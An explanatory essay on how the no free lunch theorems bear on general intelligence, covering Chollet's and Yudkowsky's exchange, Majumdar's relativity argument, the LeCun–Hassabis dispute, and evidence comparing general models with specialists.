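Hume's problem of induction also remains. Nobody can prove by logic alone that the world is regular, because an irregular world involves no contradiction. Arguing from past regularity assumes what it is meant to prove, and the result about lists of problems makes this circularity explicit. But people rely on the same unproved assumption whenever they learn from experience, so relying on it can't count against machines in particular.

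The theorems remain useful for testing explanations. Under what some people call the No Free Lunch Razor, an account of why a learner succeeds is incomplete if it includes no assumption about the world. One common account of deep learning, that neural networks succeed because they can approximate any function, fails this test. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that other methods, even simple histograms, have the same ability. The account doesn't explain why, of all the functions that fit the training data, networks tend to settle on ones that also fit new data.

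The same test applies to plans for teaching an AI system human values from examples. A record of people's choices fits many accounts of what they value, and these can disagree about situations that the record doesn't cover. No algorithm is guaranteed to extrapolate correctly without some assumption about how values in familiar cases relate to values in new ones. Recognising objects in photographs also requires an assumption of this kind, and machines do it well, so needing one doesn't make the task impossible. But a wrong assumption about values is harder to detect, because people can usually spot a mislabelled photograph but may not agree on the right answer in a moral situation that nobody has faced before.

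## Researchers who cite the theorems against general intelligence, and the answers

Researchers who cite the theorems against general intelligence make different claims, and an answer to one may not answer the others. Some say that the theorems prove general intelligence impossible. Others say only that "general" means nothing until someone specifies a range of tasks. Still others argue that a specialist will beat a generalist with the same resources.

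### The claim that general intelligence is impossible

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He wrote that we know this "for a fact" because no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. In an intelligence explosion, an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines were far ahead of us. Chollet thought intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses, so there is no general problem-solver to start an explosion.

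Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his main example, a predictor sees the past flips of a coin that may be biased and gives a probability that the next flip will be heads.

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that a coin has some fixed chance of heads, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails.

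Yudkowsky compares this rule with two other predictors. One always gives heads a probability of 0.73. The other treats every sequence of flips as equally likely, as a uniform prior does, so it still says 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row. One can score all three with the same logarithmic penalty as Schurz's forecaster, under which always saying 1/2 costs one bit per flip. Over 1,000 flips, the total penalties in bits are:

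| Heads in 1,000 flips | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | All sequences equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 841 | 846 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 1,789 | 372 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1,172 | 1,005 | 1,000 |

Someone who knows in advance that the chance of heads is 0.73 gains only 5 bits over Laplace's rule, but loses more than 1,400 by assuming 0.73 when the chance is really 0.07. Laplace's rule does slightly worse than the equal weighting when heads and tails are about even, as they are in most possible sequences. Yudkowsky grants that this may not be a free lunch, but considers the loss small.

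Laplace's rule misses many patterns. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a probability of 1/3 for heads, while a person soon predicts each flip almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, if anyone could run it, would find any pattern that a short program generates. Yudkowsky therefore informally orders the predictors from less to more general: the fixed guess, Laplace's rule, a person and Solomonoff induction. Each does well in a wider range of the environments that the real world tends to produce than the one before.

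This is a good answer to Chollet, because one predictor can be more general than another even if none succeeds everywhere. An intelligence explosion requires a machine that is more general than people, or better at the same things, and the theorems don't imply that people are at the limit. But the coin example doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so its place at the top of the order is little evidence of how general a real machine could be.

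Chollet also asks whether a human brain could learn to control the body of an octopus. Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 and can't learn anything else. Or it might be like a Laplace predictor that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That predictor also begins at 0.73, but it falls to 0.13 after 1,000 flips with 70 heads. So evidence that a brain starts out specialised doesn't show that it must stay specialised.

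Chollet has a better argument that doesn't need the theorem. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, which says that a brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment is what currently limits our intelligence. Yudkowsky points to Go, which people learn from stronger players and a long record of past games. By playing only against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero learned in three days to play far better than any human. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without the culture that people need. However, Go has exact rules that a computer can simulate very quickly, whereas a new drug or material needs slow physical tests.

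The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more dismissive in his 2017 blog post *Quickies*. He called the theorem a trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem, and thought that citing it in a discussion of AI's limits was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to an impossibility proof by computer scientists' standards.

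In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Byrnes tests the claim by imagining one AI that does the work of the whole world's research system, printing original papers in every field every few minutes. It could think 1,000 times faster than the people in that system and copy any of them at will without violating the theorems, because the research system already exists and the theorems don't distinguish between one machine and millions of people. The example shows only that the theorems allow such an AI, which might be impossible for some other reason. For example, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue against AGI without the theorems in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, on the grounds that mathematics can't adequately model systems as complex as human beings.

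### The claim that "general" needs a range of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the statement "this system is an AGI" is neither true nor false until one specifies a set of tasks, how much weight each task gets, a way to score performance, and a budget. Majumdar uses the no free lunch theorems to reject a popular definition of an AGI as a system that can learn any task from data.

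Majumdar's central proof applies to any system that does better on one task than on another. If the pass mark is set between its two scores, the system passes when all the weight is on the task it does better and fails when all the weight is on the other. Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest possible average, over every way of weighting the tasks, is its score on its worst task. A system that scores 99% on 999 tasks and zero on one more would therefore have a lowest possible average of zero.

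Neither proof needs the no free lunch theorems. Both apply to anything that is better at some tasks than others, including doctors, and people can still sensibly say that one doctor is better than another. Majumdar's point does count against claims of generality with no stated range of tasks. But once someone names a range, such as all paid human work, whether a system covers it is a question of fact.

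Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as an AGI. The proof doesn't establish this for every system, because only a system that already fails as often as the definition allows is that fragile. If the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the system currently fails on none, more than 5% of the weight would have to move to tasks it can't do before it stopped qualifying.

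Two prominent researchers argued over the concept of general intelligence in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense. He said people use it to mean human intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play.

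Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning, but held that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains and large AI models as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. As for chess, he thought it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it at all.

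LeCun and three co-authors responded in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

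Both arguments have a flaw. A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but learning means finding the right program from data, which is much harder. Legg proved that every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence, so no computer could meet Hassabis's standard taken literally. The flaw in the reply from LeCun's side is that every physical system can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, even one that uses all the matter in the universe for storage. We therefore can't use that fraction to judge whether people are narrow or broad in any sense that matters.

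The distinction Hassabis wanted to draw doesn't depend on Turing machines. Byrnes had explained it more simply in his *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). The word "general" in AGI allows exceptions, as it does in "in general, Boston has nice weather", but not in "a general proof".

Goldfeder and colleagues reject this looser use. They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and measurable. Citing the no free lunch theorem, they argue that definitions covering every computable task are infeasible. They call definitions that cover only what people can do inconsistent, because human ability isn't truly general. They quote Chollet, who by 2019 was calling human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", and call this a contradiction in terms. But by this reasoning no definition could pass, because any feasible one would cover less than everything and so be inconsistent. They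 expect to be told that this is only semantics, and reply that semantics matters a great deal when a field is choosing its goal. That may be a reason to choose a better name, but it doesn't make the systems that people call AGI any harder to build.

### The claim that specialists win on a finite budget

The argument about budgets deserves more attention because it concerns tasks people want done. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, made it in a 2022 podcast interview that Byrnes quotes at length. He began with the theorem, but granted that "all possible tasks" includes bizarre ones nobody needs, and that there is no proof about the rest. He accepted that an AI could be as general as a person, perhaps somewhat more. Still, he expected that no single system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about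 your grandmother's latest visit.

Goldfeder and colleagues put the argument in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They think it highly unlikely that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would beat a specialist at either.

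This doesn't follow from the no free lunch theorems, which don't involve energy and imply that specialists have no advantage on average. The argument from energy also depends on the assumption that work on one task doesn't help with any other.

How much a generalist loses depends on how much its tasks have in common. Suppose ten tasks each need 10 units of their own training, plus 90 units of training in skills they all share, such as reading. One system for all ten tasks needs 190 units, while ten specialists need 1,000. Someone who wants only one task done will still prefer a specialist, which needs only 100 units. If the tasks have nothing in common, the generalist saves nothing. It may even do worse, because learning one task can interfere with another, which Goldfeder and colleagues call negative transfer.

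*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on LessWrong, treats the no free lunch theorems as uninteresting but raises the possibility that a stronger theorem might show that generalists are weak. In its example, an AI's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific abilities, each rated from 0 to 100. An AI rated 10 on all three has a power of 1,000, while one rated 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the specialist is the better choice.

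Only experience can settle whether they take the same effort. One reader objected that people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced a specialist in either. In that case, producing a general learner that then specialised was faster.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if a language model predicts a mixture of tasks as well as any model could, it also predicts each task in the mixture as well as any model could, so no specialist can beat it. The model can't make up for a shortfall on one task by doing better than the best possible on another. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model of a given size can predict that well, and the argument about budgets concerns models that can't.

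### Generalists and specialists on the same tasks

*π0.7* (2026) tests the laundry half of the example on robots. It compares a general robot model with separate models that each had extra training for a single task. The general model matched the specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it got more done per hour when building boxes and folding varied laundry. The specialists belonged to the previous generation, π0.6, so some of the gain may come from other differences between the generations rather than from generality.

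General models do less well with proteins. *Calpha* (2026), a project to improve them, describes structure prediction as routine for specialised systems such as AlphaFold but not yet an ability of general-purpose language models. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) tested general models on 12 proteins. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was 76% accurate at sorting parts of each protein into three basic structural types, while always guessing a single type would have been at most 57% accurate. The researchers didn't run AlphaFold for comparison. Fable 5.2 was also erratic at predicting which distant parts of a protein touch, getting 18 of 19 contacts right for one protein and none for two others.

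In *RumiFold*, Lu and Bau (2026) trained a chat model to fold proteins. It became about as accurate as SimpleFold, a dedicated system, though they don't claim that it matches AlphaFold. It also set a new record on a standard test of predicting what proteins do, and could describe their functions in ordinary language. Their experiments indicate that the model uses the folded structure when it makes those predictions. The two abilities seem to help each other, the reverse of negative transfer.

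Results are also mixed on question-answering tasks. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised models 25.0%. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) found that Jev, a model built to choose from a fixed set of answers, was a good alternative to general models on some tasks. But on the mathematics test MathQA, it scored 17.7 percentage points below the median of the leading general models.

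Medicine provides an example on the other side. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated answers to questions that had come up in patient care. OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, scored above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy, usefulness and quality of sources.

Breadth can also lower a single model's performance. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first in settings limited to one domain and then in a general one. Most scored 10% to 30% lower on average in the general setting.

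Most of these comparisons don't test the argument about budgets directly, because they give the generalist and the specialist unequal resources. *Science Edge Evaluation* acknowledges that differences in size and training could explain its result. A large general model that beats a small specialist may still lose to a specialist that cost as much to build. But anyone choosing a system today must choose from those that exist, and for many tasks nobody has spent as much on a specialist as companies spend on general models.

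Byrnes answers Richards differently. If an AI as general as a competent person had to fold proteins and didn't know how, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read the literature and try to invent it. Byrnes grants that folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but says that designing and building a system for either job takes many of the same skills. He thinks the mathematician John von Neumann might well succeed at either project if given 30 years, a laboratory and plenty of money. On this view, the AI doesn't need to outperform AlphaFold with its own general-purpose machinery, as long as it knows when to use a specialist system and how to build one.

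Goldfeder and colleagues end up close to this position. They accept that a broad system could match a protein specialist if it contained specialised parts, and they recommend combining strong specialists into larger systems. They propose that the field aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They don't define "useful", so by Majumdar's standard this goal is incomplete too. But an AI that met the goal would be a superintelligence in the usual sense, even if it needed a separate specialist for every task.

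Richards similarly suggested in his interview that an AI could in principle work like a society, which is good at both art and science because it can call on different people for each. He wondered to what extent anyone would call that an AGI, and Byrnes replied that he absolutely would.
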